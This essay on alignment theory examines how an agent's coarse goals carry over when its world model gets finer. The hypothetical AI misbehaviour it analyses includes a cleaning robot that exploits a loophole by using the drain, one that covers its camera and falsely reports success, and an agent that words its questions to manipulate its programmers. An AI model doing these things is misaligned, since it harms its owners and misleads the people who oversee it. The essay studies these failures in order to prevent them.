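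Whether lonsdaleite inherits the value placed on diamond can depend on which stones a person has already valued. Suppose a collector learns that some treasured meteorite diamonds contain both lonsdaleite and cubic diamond. The collector is then in the same position as the species with its chilli peppers, and both structures inherit the value by default. For a jeweller who has only ever seen cubic stones, lonsdaleite is a new substance.

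Yudkowsky also suggests asking what people would value if they had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had told them to be upset about it. This works well for heat but helps less with lonsdaleite, because the people who know its structure best use different names for it.

Another kind of rescue is possible when the agent held a false theory about the thing it valued. Suppose the species had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that caloric was what made warmth good. On learning that caloric doesn't exist, it could look for the nearest real thing, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky finds it more appealing to go back to the feelings about warmth that came before the theory. For diamond, this would mean asking why someone wanted carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. Amorphous carbon might do if they wanted a hard coating, but not if they wanted gems. This helps only if the definition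 summarised some other wish. The diamond maximiser values the atoms themselves, so it has no earlier reason to go back to.

Yudkowsky doesn't settle how much of a person's explicit moral thinking to keep. In one example, a woman who believes in private property realises that property consists of atoms, some of which her body constantly exchanges with the air. She could rebuild her view from her feelings about ownership and reward, or she could just say that people can own atoms, since her belief never depended on a mistake about physics.

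### Splintering and extrapolation

Armstrong starts by observing that most words describe bundles of features that usually occur together. *Model splintering* happens when concepts that work in one model break down in another, and *concept extrapolation* means extending them to the new model. When the concept is a goal or value, he calls these *value splintering* and *value extrapolation*.

One of his examples is the move from the ideal gas laws to the more accurate van der Waals equations. The ideal gas laws relate pressure, volume, temperature and amount of substance in the same way for every gas. The van der Waals equations also include the volume of the molecules, which varies from gas to gas. One state in the old model, such as a litre of gas at a certain temperature and pressure, therefore becomes several in the new one, including a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen. The map back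 to the old model leaves out the molecules' volume. Although the new model is finer, a goal about temperature still has one obvious extension.

Other changes split a concept into several. The everyday idea of temperature led both to a precise quantity in physics and to the study of how warm things feel. Armstrong tells Filan that there weren't really several ways to carry Newtonian concepts such as inertial mass into relativity, which is hard to reconcile with Field's view. But Armstrong adds that physicists may have discarded other candidates. If so, the extension looks unique partly because people have already chosen it.

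Past experience can leave a boundary case completely open, as Armstrong shows with coloured blocks whose features always go together. His argument also applies to diamond. Apart from atoms at surfaces and defects, ordinary diamond is always both cubic and fourfold bonded. Suppose the value of a gram of carbon is

$$V = \alpha\,[\text{cubic}] + \beta\,[\text{fourfold bonds}], \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

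where each bracket is 1 if the carbon has that property and 0 if it doesn't. A gram of ordinary diamond is worth 1 whatever the weights are. A gram of lonsdaleite is worth β, which could be any number, including a negative one. No amount of experience with ordinary diamond would narrow this down.

The order in which an agent learns things can hide the problem. Suppose its first model describes only bonds. The agent will naturally count lonsdaleite as diamond when it finds some, and go on counting bonds after it learns how layers stack. An agent that knew about both bonds and stacking from the start, but had seen only ordinary diamond, would notice two candidates for what "diamond" means. Armstrong therefore recommends comparing each new model with the one in which people originally gave the goal, rather than with the latest revision.

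### Mixing the extensions or counting only clear cases

An agent that has found several candidates could average them. With equal weights on the three sharpenings in the laboratory example, a day is worth 3 if the laboratory makes ordinary diamond, about 3.3 if it makes lonsdaleite and about 2.7 if it makes amorphous carbon. The agent would therefore make only lonsdaleite, which is not diamond under IUPAC's definition. Ordinary diamond would be worth more than lonsdaleite if the cubic-only sharpening had a weight of more than 40%.

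Armstrong prefers a conservative mix with diminishing returns, such as the sum of the logarithms of the different values. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the agent can't let the value under any sharpening fall to zero. In the example, it would spend five sixths of its time on ordinary diamond and one sixth on lonsdaleite. It would average 2.5 grams of diamond a day by the strictest sharpening and 3.3 by the other two. Each figure is below the best possible for its sharpening (3, 5 and 8 grams), but none is disastrously low.

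Armstrong thinks many human values would combine well in this way. Most people have no settled view of how many lives the Mona Lisa is worth, but hardly any reasonable answer leads to a world without art or one without people.

Filan objects that two extensions can be exact opposites. Suppose someone wants a high bank balance. In one extension, they always will. In another, they will want it until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps growing, reaches a certain length, and will then want a low balance. Both extensions fit everything the person has done so far, but once the blockchain reaches that length, the two have nothing in common for a mix to preserve. A negative β in the formula for diamond would cause the same problem.

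Armstrong concedes that the mix is only a placeholder and doesn't work for directly opposed values. He argues that strange extensions tend to cancel out, because for each one that reverses a value there is another that suddenly doubles it. Filan replies that averaging a value with its opposite gives zero, so the agent would stop caring about anything. Armstrong then appeals to simplicity, and to the fact that people don't want their values to reverse for no reason. That is a sensible answer, but it means the result depends mostly on which extensions are candidates. Armstrong thinks getting the right extension onto the list is harder than choosing from it.

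A simpler policy is to count only the clear cases, meaning those that count on every sharpening of the concept. IUPAC's rule for carbon films is similar, since a film can't be called "diamond" until someone proves that it has a full lattice. Under this policy, the laboratory would make only ordinary diamond and lose the chance to make more of what counts as diamond on other sharpenings, which seems a small loss.

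With persons, the same policy can be reckless, because an agent that protects only clear cases of persons gives chimpanzees no protection. Armstrong gives a similar example about people whose amnesia prevents them from forming new memories. If designers decide that such people don't have "true happiness", an AI that maximises true happiness could freely sacrifice these people's happiness. A cautious agent would protect any being that is a person on some reasonable sharpening, but if there are many reasonable sharpenings, this could rule out many ordinary activities. Whether to draw the line narrowly or widely depends on which mistake is worse, and the agent can't learn that from the concept alone.

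Armstrong also suggests not creating difficult cases in the first place. A laboratory can easily decide not to make lonsdaleite, but chimpanzees already exist.

### Asking people

When two ways of counting diamond lead to different plans, the agent could ask its programmers which they meant, instead of betting on a mixture of the two. This would work well for deciding whether carbon-14 counts, because the question is short and the programmers probably know whether they want radioactive diamonds.

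Asking people is less useful if they have no answer to give. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are undefined. More feedback resolves the first kind, but when a preference is undefined, people may make up an answer on the spot that would have been different on another day.

The wording of the question can also influence the answer. People are likely to say yes to "Is diamond made from a heavier isotope still diamond?" and no to "Do you want radioactive material in your stock?" If an agent can predict the reply to every question it might ask, it can choose its own goal by choosing the question, and people will have approved the result. Armstrong considers training the agent on examples of manipulative and honest questions, but "manipulative" is another concept with boundary cases, and a sufficiently capable agent could also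 predict how people would label new examples. In the interview with Filan, he calls asking the human "more of a practical stopgap for current systems".

The agent also has to identify its programmers again whenever its model changes. A description that depends little on physics, such as "whoever caused this agent's code to exist", might make this easier. The agent needs to recognise only a few clear examples of people, which is much easier than settling every borderline case of "person".

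That reassurance fails when the question is who counts as a person. The designers' choice of whom to consult already gives some beings a say and leaves others out, and some of those whose status is in question, such as chimpanzees and embryos, cannot answer a survey.

### Is every extension a value judgement?

One can object that each of these proposals disguises a choice. Someone who rules that lonsdaleite counts, or that chimpanzees don't, has decided what matters, and no fact about the old concept forced that decision.

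Yudkowsky accepts much of this. He compares an agent that is unsure whether moving particles can matter with one that has stopped caring about warmth and one that values warmth as the motion of particles. The second and third are both consistent, so wanting to be consistent doesn't help the first choose between them. Arbital therefore defends the default by appealing to the intuitions of people who haven't yet decided. It argues that ending up valuing nothing because the world has parts would not be very sensible. An agent that refuses to extend its values has also made a choice.

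Other philosophers deny that every extension is a choice. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), David Lewis argues that the statements connecting an old theory's terms to a new theory may simply follow from the new theory and the definitions of the old terms, so reduction is sometimes "not only possible but unavoidable." For example, if "carbon" means whatever has a certain role in chemistry, and atoms with six protons have that role, then they are carbon, whether or not anyone wants them to be. In *Theory-Dependent Terms* (1996), Papineau grants that such definitions are imprecise, because nothing seems to determine which assumptions belong to them, but he argues that this doesn't normally make the terms' reference indeterminate. On this view, cases like Newton's "mass" are exceptions.

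Lewis and Papineau make it plausible that an agent can carry many terms into a finer model without deciding anything about values. But their arguments are about what words refer to, and a goal also depends on what its owner wants. Carbon-14 diamond is diamond by IUPAC's definition, and a battery maker may want as much of it as possible, while a jeweller would not want any in the shop. Carrying a term over by default is easiest to defend for things like protons and carbon-13, which were in every diamond the jeweller has admired. For a new material, the agent also needs to know something about what the jeweller wants.

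## Can values be attached to coarse events without any translation?

De Blanc's method gives every state of the new model a value. People don't seem to need this, since they make sensible decisions about floors and jobs without ranking arrangements of atoms. Decision theorists have several explanations of how this is possible. An agent that could reason the same way might be able to keep its coarse goal when its model improves.

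### Savage's small worlds

In Savage's theory, a *state* settles everything a person is uncertain about, a *consequence* is anything that can happen to the person, and an *act* assigns a consequence to each state. In principle, someone could apply the theory just once, to choose a plan that covers every contingency for the rest of their life. Savage thought this absurd as practical advice, because nobody can plan even a picnic that way. In 1954 he proposed that people isolate a *small world*, a simplified decision problem, from the *grand world* that contains everything relevant.

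A small world is coarse in both its states and its consequences. Each state is a set of grand-world states, and each consequence is really an act in the grand world, because its worth still depends on things the small world leaves out. Savage's example is Jones, who can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. Owning the convertible is a consequence in the small world, but its worth depends on whether Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm and whether illness in the family causes a financial emergency.

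The natural way to value such a consequence is by a summary value, its average over the grand world. This method can fail even when the average is correct. Suppose Jones is offered a ticket whose prize is the use of a convertible next summer. A week with the car is worth 10 in a warm summer and 2 in a cold one. Jones thinks the two kinds of summer are equally likely, so a week is worth 6 on average.

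| Ticket | Value using the average | True expected value |
|---|---|---|
| One week if the summer is warm | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Two weeks if the summer is cold | 0.5 × 12 = 6 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |

The average favours the wrong ticket because the weather determines both who wins and what the prize is worth. Savage's condition excludes such cases. For any two small-world consequences f and g, and any small-world event B with a probability above zero,

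$$E(f - g \mid B) = E(f - g)$$

In other words, learning that B has happened must not change the expected difference in value between the prizes. A small world that satisfies both this condition and Savage's axioms is a *microcosm*. Someone who uses average values in a microcosm will make the same choices as they would in the grand world. A draw of numbered tickets from a drum usually meets the condition, because the numbers make no other difference to the winner's life. If people use the drain more often when the bin is full, the clear floor fails the condition, because "clear" is worth less at those times.

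Consistent choices don't prove that the condition holds. Jones could choose among tickets like these without ever violating the axioms, because a different set of probabilities would explain the same choices. If an observer assumed that a week with the car was always worth 6, Jones would seem to give a warm summer a probability of

$$Q(\text{warm}) = \frac{0.5 \times 10}{6} \approx 0.83$$

Savage uses the term *pseudo-microcosm* for a small world that satisfies the axioms but may have the wrong probabilities in this way. He proved that the average values always work as utilities there if they are combined with Q instead of the person's real probabilities. So someone who infers an agent's goals from its choices in a small world could misread a preference for warm weather as a belief about the forecast.

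Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled by a pseudo-microcosm. But he could find no practical test for his condition that didn't rely on knowledge of the grand world, and he considered this a reason for caution. He also had no general rule for choosing a small world and suspected the choice was a matter of judgement and experience.

One of Savage's simplifications matters when someone delegates a task. He suggests treating a cash prize, which is an opportunity to choose among many purchases, as equivalent to the best of them. This is reasonable if the winner does the shopping. But if an owner asks for a clear floor and a robot chooses the method, the robot may rank using the drain as the best option.

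Later writers have asked what happens when nobody can describe the grand world. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) defines a small world as a situation whose structure the learner fully knows, and a large world as one where the learner doesn't know or anticipate everything that might be relevant. Jones can at least list holidays and illness as things to consider, but a robot that doesn't know that drains exist cannot check whether the value of "clear" depends on them.

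### Desirability at every level of detail

Jeffrey's theory, often called the Jeffrey-Bolker theory after the mathematician who supplied its axioms, has no separate states and consequences. Probability and desirability both belong to propositions. If X₁, X₂ and so on are mutually exclusive and together cover every way X could be true, then

$$\text{des}(X) = \sum_i P(X_i \mid X)\,\text{des}(X_i)$$

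This is the formula behind summary value, but it doesn't require the fine values to be assigned first. It is a rule for consistency between levels that applies to every way of dividing X.

Let X be the proposition that the robot runs its usual cleaning program. The program leaves the floor clear 80% of the time, which is worth 9.25 on average, and otherwise leaves it dirty, which is worth 0. With these two cells,

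$$\text{des}(X) = 0.8 \times 9.25 + 0.2 \times 0 = 7.4$$

Now divide "clear" into bin and drain. The program puts the dirt in the bin in 95% of the cases where it clears the floor, so the probabilities are 0.76 for the bin and 0.04 for the drain:

$$\text{des}(X) = 0.76 \times 10 + 0.04 \times (-5) + 0.2 \times 0 = 7.4$$

The result is the same because 9.25 was the average of 10 and −5 with these weights. Dividing the bin cases further, for example by the colour of the bin, would also make no difference as long as the new values averaged 10.

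But the robot can't use 9.25 for every program that clears the floor. Suppose another program succeeds 90% of the time but always uses the drain. If "clear" were worth 9.25, this program would score about 8.3 and look better than the usual one. Its real desirability is 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5. A Jeffrey agent that knows about the drain calculates this correctly, because it evaluates "the floor is clear and I ran this program" instead of "the floor is clear". So the theory allows coarse values, but those values depend on what else the agent knows or supposes.

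### Demski's case against utility functions

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) uses Jeffrey's theory to argue that a rational agent doesn't need a utility function over complete descriptions of the world. It argues against a view it calls *reductive utility*, which holds that beliefs are about possible physical configurations of the universe, that preferences come from a function assigning a number to each configuration, and that a program can calculate that number to any desired accuracy. On this view, an agent that values beauty needs a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks, and knowing all the facts about the universe leaves no uncertainty about its value.

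Demski starts with what an agent can think about. The agent infers both tables and quarks from its experience, so neither has to be more basic. It needs propositions that it can combine with "and", "or" and "not", but it doesn't need to build them from a set of complete worlds. A world is a proposition so specific that nothing can be added to it, and there may be no such propositions. The Jeffrey-Bolker axioms assume that every proposition can be divided into more specific ones. An agent that learns about quarks can therefore add propositions about them and keep valuing tables directly.

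In the essay's main example, an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program could search a complete history of the universe for the day when the agent presses the button, but if that day never comes, the program will search forever, so a computable utility function can't represent this preference. A Jeffrey agent only needs a probability that it will press the button. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/4 for the first day, 1/8 for the second and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never. Its expected utility is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day without a press and −6 after two. Pressing the button is worth 10, so it presses immediately.

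Demski prefers a version of the theory based on *logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical and logical statements so that no simple betting strategy can exploit them indefinitely. If waiting has some benefit each day, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while always believing that it would eventually press it. Demski accepts that people might strongly object to such a machine, and counts this behavior as an alignment problem.

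In a review of the essay, Kosoy agrees that a goal shouldn't depend on the latest physics but finds Jeffrey's theory only a hint of a solution. A complete solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms propositions and how their desirability changes with observations, and include a proof that the resulting agent behaves well. Kosoy also argues that there is no need to give up utility functions, because infra-Bayesian physicalism handles changes of ontology with a utility function, though it requires accepting the monotonicity principle.

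Kosoy doubts that anyone needs uncomputable preferences, and shows that Jeffrey's theory doesn't always make them manageable. Suppose nature picks a random computer program by tossing coins, and the button is pressed on day n if the program stops after n steps. Simulating any finite number of days is easy. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is Chaitin's constant, which no program can calculate to arbitrary accuracy. So the agent can't compute its expected utility, just as it couldn't compute the utility of a complete history.

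In an exchange with Demski, Kosoy outlined a simpler approach. The utility function stays in the coarse ontology it was written in, and the agent learns physics as a more detailed account of how the coarse states change. Someone who cares about people, for example, has a model of what a person is, possibly with fuzzy edges, and values whatever fits it, which is a case of inherited value. Demski replied that people have no single coarse ontology. They may think about a problem first as an economist and then as a hippie, and reconciling the two may take philosophical work that never ends. Kosoy answered that an AI should learn how people's preferences change, and that we shouldn't expect a theory of rationality to derive the changes.

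Kosoy's first objection is the most damaging for a floor robot. The rule for desirability relates propositions the agent already has, so it doesn't tell the agent what to do when it first thinks of the drain. Demski has since described the essay's contrast between two packages of ideas as "a false dichotomy for illustration", and credits Jeffrey with most of the essay's insights. Kosoy's criticism doesn't refute the narrower claim that an agent can be rational without values for complete worlds.

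### Reverse Bayesianism

Economists and philosophers have studied how agents respond to new possibilities under the name *growing awareness*. When ordinary Bayesian learning rules out possibilities, the relative probabilities of those that remain stay the same. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes a similar rule for when new possibilities appear.

In their model, a state lists the consequence that each available act would have. Suppose a robot can mop or vacuum, and either act may leave the floor clear or dirty. There are then 2² = 4 states: both methods work, only mopping works, only vacuuming works, or neither does. The robot can become aware of more in two ways:

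- It discovers a new consequence, such as a scratched floor. There are now 3² = 9 states, the four old ones and five new ones. This *expands* the state space.
- It discovers a new act, such as sweeping. There are now 2³ = 8 states, because each old state divides in two according to what sweeping would do. This *refines* the state space.

In both cases, the rule preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the old states. If the robot thought it was three times as likely that only mopping works as that only vacuuming works, it should still think so afterwards. An expansion lowers the old states' probabilities in proportion, while a refinement turns each old state into a cell and keeps the same ratios between the cells. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms about choice. A later version by Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) also allows a new consequence to rule out some of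 the old states.

Values are equally stable in this theory. One axiom requires people to rank gambles over the old consequences as they did before, so the new utility function agrees with the old one wherever both apply. The theory leaves the value of a scratched floor open, apart from the general requirements of expected utility theory. Discovering the option of sweeping leaves all the values unchanged, because it adds no consequences.

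The drain fits neither case, because it divides an existing consequence. If the robot replaces "clear" with "clear by bin" and "clear by drain", the theorem no longer applies, since it requires every old consequence to remain on the list. The robot could instead keep the old entry for the bin and add the drain as a new consequence. The bin would then keep the old value of "clear", and the robot could give the drain any value.

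### Objections to the rule

Philosophers who extended the rule from Karni and Vierø's states to propositions in general ran into counterexamples. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone going to a cinema that may be showing a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. The person then realises that the film's language may be easy or difficult. The cinema's owner is simple-minded, so the language is probably easy, and the person associates easy language with thrillers.

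Suppose the person first thought thrillers and comedies were equally likely. They now think there is an 80% chance that the film's language is easy, and that 70% of easy films but only 30% of difficult ones are thrillers. The probability of a thriller should then rise to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. This is a pure refinement, yet the ratio between thriller and comedy has changed. The same can happen in an expansion. Someone who suspects that their partner is having an affair with a friend may become less sure after realising that the two could be planning a surprise party.

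A defender of the rule could say that the person first becomes aware of language difficulty, with all the old ratios intact, and then learns something from it. Steele and Stefánsson reply that this later learning would be odd, because nothing would prompt it. They conclude that the rule holds only when the new possibilities are not evidence for one old proposition over another. That seems right, but it means that someone has to judge what a new distinction is evidence for before applying the rule.

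Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, presents two cases that have the same structure but require different answers.

| | Someone is singing in the shower | Someone tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Old possibilities, 50% each | The landlord; Bob, the only known tenant | Heads; tails, which always shows a lion |
| New possibility | Another tenant | Tails with a picture of Stonehenge |
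| Ratio that should stay the same | Landlord to Bob | Heads to tails |

In the shower case, "Bob" and "a tenant" at first describe the same possibility. The unrestricted rule requires them to remain equally probable, which leaves no probability for the other tenant. It is more sensible to keep the landlord and Bob equally probable, perhaps at a third each, and let the probability of a tenant rise to two thirds. In the coin case, "lion" and "tails" also start out equivalent, but "tails", the broader description, should keep its 50%, and some of the lion's probability should move to Stonehenge.

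These cases have the same formal structure, so Mahtani argues that no formal restriction can repair the rule. Mahtani's explanation is that people have attitudes even to possibilities that haven't occurred to them. A first-time visitor to a large shared house would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while a close friend who had often stayed in Bob's small flat would be astonished.

Others draw different lessons. Roussos (2024) argues in *Awareness revision and belief extension* that Mahtani's cases call for a theory of how awareness itself changes before any rule for extending beliefs. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that orthodox Bayesianism can already describe growing awareness, as an increase in a person's ability to tell possibilities apart.

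### Which description carries the value?

These disputes are mostly about probabilities, but similar problems arise for values. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, a book on decisions with unknown possibilities, Steele and Stefánsson take people's basic values as given and leave the analysis of those values to others.

An agent who learns finer distinctions may have to change the value they give a coarse event. The philosopher Richard Bradley, whom Mahtani quotes, disagrees, holding that finding one's categories too coarse gives no reason to change one's attitude to the coarse prospects themselves. Suppose an owner who has never thought about drains values a clear floor at 10, because they assume that the dirt goes in the bin. They then learn that 5% of the dirt goes down the drain, and they value clearing the floor that way at −5. A clear floor is now worth 9.25 to them. To keep it at 10, they would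 have to raise the value of using the bin to about 10.8, only because they had learned about the drain.

Mahtani's cases also have a parallel. Before the owner thought of the drain, "the floor is clear" and "the dirt is in the bin" covered the same situations, and both were worth 10. An owner who cares only about the floor should keep the value of 10 for "the floor is clear", and one who also cares about the drain should keep it for "the dirt is in the bin". Both owners started with the same valuations, so no rule that uses only those numbers can suit both.

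A robot choosing between the bin and the drain has to give the drain some value. In Jeffrey's framework, it can treat the owner's opinion of the drain as another uncertainty. Suppose it assigns probability p to the owner valuing the drain as much as the bin, at 10, and otherwise expects the drain to be worth −5. After subtracting 3 for the effort of using the bin and 1 for the drain, the bin is worth 7 and the drain is worth 15p − 6, so the robot should use the drain only if p is more than about 87%. It would need to know something about the owner, or about people in general, to estimate p.

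## Does the gap between the two levels create loopholes?

The gap creates loopholes when a cell contains fine states that differ in value and the agent has even a slight reason to pick a bad one. The floor robot has such a reason because washing dirt down the drain takes less effort than carrying it to the bin. The amount of harm depends on how much the values in a cell differ and how much of the cell the agent can reach.

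### Three faults that look alike

Suppose the owner asks for a clear floor and is unhappy with the result. The goal itself may have been wrong. Perhaps builders with muddy boots were due back within the hour, so a clear floor was worth nothing that day. The owner could have noticed this mistake without knowing how the robot cleans.

The robot might also tamper with the measurement by sticking a photograph of clean floorboards over its camera, then report success. The floor would still be dirty, so the robot wouldn't have achieved the goal even in coarse terms.

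With a *loophole between levels*, the floor really is clear and the camera correctly shows this. The owner is pleased at first but objects after learning that the dirt went down the drain.

These faults need different remedies. A better camera would reveal the photograph, but neither a perfect camera pointed at the floor nor more thought about whether a clear floor is desirable would reveal the drain. The classification also depends on what the goal refers to. If the designers define success as "the camera shows a clear floor", covering the lens satisfies the goal as written and becomes a loophole between the camera image and the floor. Below, "clear" refers to the floor itself.

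### Why the robot chooses the drain

The robot knows about the bin and the drain, but its goal gives every clear floor the owner's average value of 9.25. It subtracts each method's effort from that value and picks the method with the highest score.

| Method | Robot's score | True worth after effort |
|---|---|---|
| Put the dirt in the bin | 9.25 − 3 = 6.25 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Wash it down the drain | 9.25 − 1 = 8.25 | −5 − 1 = −6 |
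| Leave it on the floor | 0 | 0 |

The robot uses the drain and delivers −6, when using the bin would have delivered 7. It causes a loss of 13 to save 2 units of effort. It would have made the same choice to save 0.01, because the goal gives both methods the same value and the robot chooses between them by effort alone.

Correcting the figure of 9.25 wouldn't make the robot use the bin, because the drain scores 2 more than the bin whatever value the owner gives to "clear". The robot uses the drain if that value is above 1 and leaves the floor dirty if it is below 1. To get the robot to use the bin, the owner has to mention the drain or limit how the robot chooses among clear states.

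An older robot with the same goal that couldn't reach the drain would have used the bin and delivered 7. Its good record would therefore be poor evidence of how a more capable robot would behave.

### What restraint costs

One possible limit is to make the robot choose among clear states as people usually do, with the bin 95% of the time and the drain 5% of the time. The expected result is

$$0.95 \times 7 + 0.05 \times (-6) = 6.35$$

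The robot's own scores give the same forecast, since 0.95 × 6.25 + 0.05 × 8.25 = 6.35. The unrestrained robot expects 8.25, but the actual result is −6.

For this owner, copying people is worth 0.65 less than always using the bin. The loss is larger if the owner cares only about the floor and values every clear floor at 9.25. The drain is then the best method, worth 8.25, and copying people is worth 1.9 less. Also, if someone invents a harmless method that takes almost no effort, a robot that copies people won't use it until they do.

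In 2015, the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a compromise called *quantilisation*. The designers start with a base distribution, such as what people usually do and how often they do it. The agent ranks these options by score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one at random in proportion to the original probabilities. With q = 1, the agent copies people, and as q approaches zero, it picks the option with the highest score.

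Keeping a fraction q multiplies the probability of any option by at most 1/q, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent copied people. This guarantee is useful because it holds even if no one knows what the hidden harms are.

Suppose people try to clean a floor 100 times. They put the dirt in the bin 76 times, put it down the drain 4 times, and give up and leave it 20 times. The robot ranks the drain highest, then the bin, then giving up.

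| Fraction kept (q) | Drain | Bin | Dirt left | Expected true worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 76% | 20% | 5.08 |
| 0.8 | 5% | 95% | 0% | 6.35 |
| 0.4 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 5.70 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 1.80 |
| 0.04 | 100% | 0% | 0% | −6.00 |

Lowering q to 0.8 helps because it removes the failed attempts. Lowering it further only replaces attempts that use the bin with attempts that use the drain. The robot can't find this turning point from its scores, because its expected score keeps rising as q falls. Somebody has to choose q, and the best choice depends on the harms that the scores leave out.

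The guarantee also weakens over repeated choices. Suppose the drain blocks only if the robot uses it three times in a row. With q = 0.4, each use is 2.5 times as likely as it is for people, but three uses in a row are about 16 times as likely. The designers can avoid this by applying the method once to whole sequences of actions, but they then need a base distribution over sequences. The method also offers little protection if people themselves often do something disastrous, because it keeps the robot close to their habits.

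### When there is no loophole

Quantilisation is unnecessary if the coarse value is exactly right for every state the agent can reach. This holds when value is inherited and there are no boundary cases. If the owner cares only about the floor, the robot is right to use the drain.

The second condition matters as much as the first. Suppose the robot can also sweep the dirt under a rug for an effort of 0.5, and its designers' version of τ counts a floor as clear if no dirt is visible. This option scores 8.75, which is higher than the drain's score. The owner may never have considered whether a floor with dirt under the rug is clear. A boundary case that people rarely meet can become the robot's standard method because it takes little effort.

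Loopholes are also impossible if the cells are uniform, meaning that all the reachable states in each cell are worth the same. For example, the owner who dislikes the drain might install a filter that makes it harmless, so that both methods produce a floor worth 10. Locking the drain would also work, because the only clear state the robot could still reach would be the one with the dirt in the bin. Unlike inherited value, this protection depends on the circumstances, and the owner loses it if the filter fails or the robot learns to open the lock.

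A coarse model can pass lumpability and the other tests of prediction without meeting either condition.

### A limit on the loss

Cells are seldom perfectly uniform, but a small spread of values can do only limited damage. Let F(s) be the true worth of a fine state after effort, and G(s) the score the agent gives it. Suppose they differ by at most ε in every state the agent can reach. Let s* be the truly best state and ŝ the one with the highest score. Then

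$$F(\hat{s}) \;\ge\; G(\hat{s}) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; G(s^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; F(s^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because the agent chose the state with the highest score. The agent therefore loses at most 2ε. The loss can get arbitrarily close to 2ε if two states have the same coarse value, one is truly ε better than that value and the other ε worse, and the worse one takes slightly less effort.

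In the floor example, the largest error is the drain's 14.25, so the limit on the loss is 28.5. The score is 14.25 too high for the drain and 0.75 too low for the bin, a combined error of 15, but the robot saves 2 units of effort, so the actual loss is 13.

Many agents act repeatedly, and the standard theory gives less weight to later rewards. It multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. If the value of each step is wrong by at most ε, the total value of any plan is wrong by at most

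$$\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

By the same argument, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1−γ). This is 20ε for a discount factor γ of 0.9 and 200ε for 0.99, so an agent that plans further ahead needs a more accurate goal to get the same guarantee.

All of this depends on the error being small in every reachable state, not just on average. In the floor example, the average error over people's own cleanings is zero, but the largest error over reachable states, ε, is 14.25. The largest error can also grow even if nobody changes the goal. If the robot learns to use a solvent that clears the dirt but ruins the floorboards, and the owner would value that result at −100, ε rises to 109.25.

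### Agents that plan in the coarse model

Computer scientists have proved similar limits for agents that use coarse models to save computing time. They usually work with *Markov decision processes*, which extend Markov chains by having an agent take an action and receive a reward at each step. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action.

*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016) merges fine states into cells and gives each cell a summary value, the weighted average of its states' rewards. The agent finds the best plan for this coarse model and follows that plan in the real one, so it takes the same action in every fine state of a cell.

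One of their rules for merging uses *optimal action values*. The optimal action value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes the action there and behaves optimally afterwards. If these values differ by at most ε between merged states, for every action, the agent loses at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof has three steps. Action values in the coarse model are within ε/(1−γ) of the true ones. A single action chosen using the coarse values can therefore be worse than the best action by up to 2ε/(1−γ), by the same reasoning as for the floor robot. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, which gives the other factor of 1/(1−γ).

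This limit can't be compared directly with 2ε/(1−γ), though it looks worse, because ε measures different things in the two. In the floor robot's limit, ε is an error in the value of one step, and the agent predicts its surroundings perfectly. For Abel and colleagues, ε is a difference in long-run value, which already includes differences in what happens later.

Their guarantees also become uninformative unless ε is small. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no agent can earn or lose more than 1/(1−γ) in total. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the guarantee is informative only if ε is below 0.05. Merging states with similar immediate rewards and similar transition probabilities gives a much weaker guarantee, which weakens further as the number of states grows. With a thousand states and the same discount factor, ε has to be below about 0.000006.

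A newer bound separates the two sources of error. In *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026), Kandemir and Çelikok consider tasks with a fixed number of steps, H, and no discounting. Let η_R be the largest difference in reward between two merged states for the same action. Let η_P be the largest difference in their probabilities of moving to each cell, added up over the cells. The loss per task is then at most a constant times

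$$H\eta_R + \tfrac{1}{2}H^2\eta_P$$

An error in the rewards can do harm once per step, but an error in the transitions can put the agent in the wrong place for all the remaining steps, so the effect of a transition error grows with the square of H.

Kandemir and Çelikok prove that, in the worst case, no agent that sees only the coarse state can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In their example, two merged states require opposite actions. The correct action gives a chance of reaching a permanently rewarding state, and the wrong one gives none. The agent can't tell the two states apart, so it is right half the time however long it trains. With ten steps and η_P = 0.2, an agent that sees the fine states and acts optimally earns about 2.9 per task, while one that sees only the coarse states earns about 1.6.

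Merged states always have the same rewards in this example, so the whole loss comes from poor prediction, and a finer model would remove it. The floor robot, by contrast, predicts perfectly where the dirt will go but does harm because its goal gives two very different outcomes the same value. A finer model therefore fixes prediction errors but gives the agent more ways to exploit errors in its goal.

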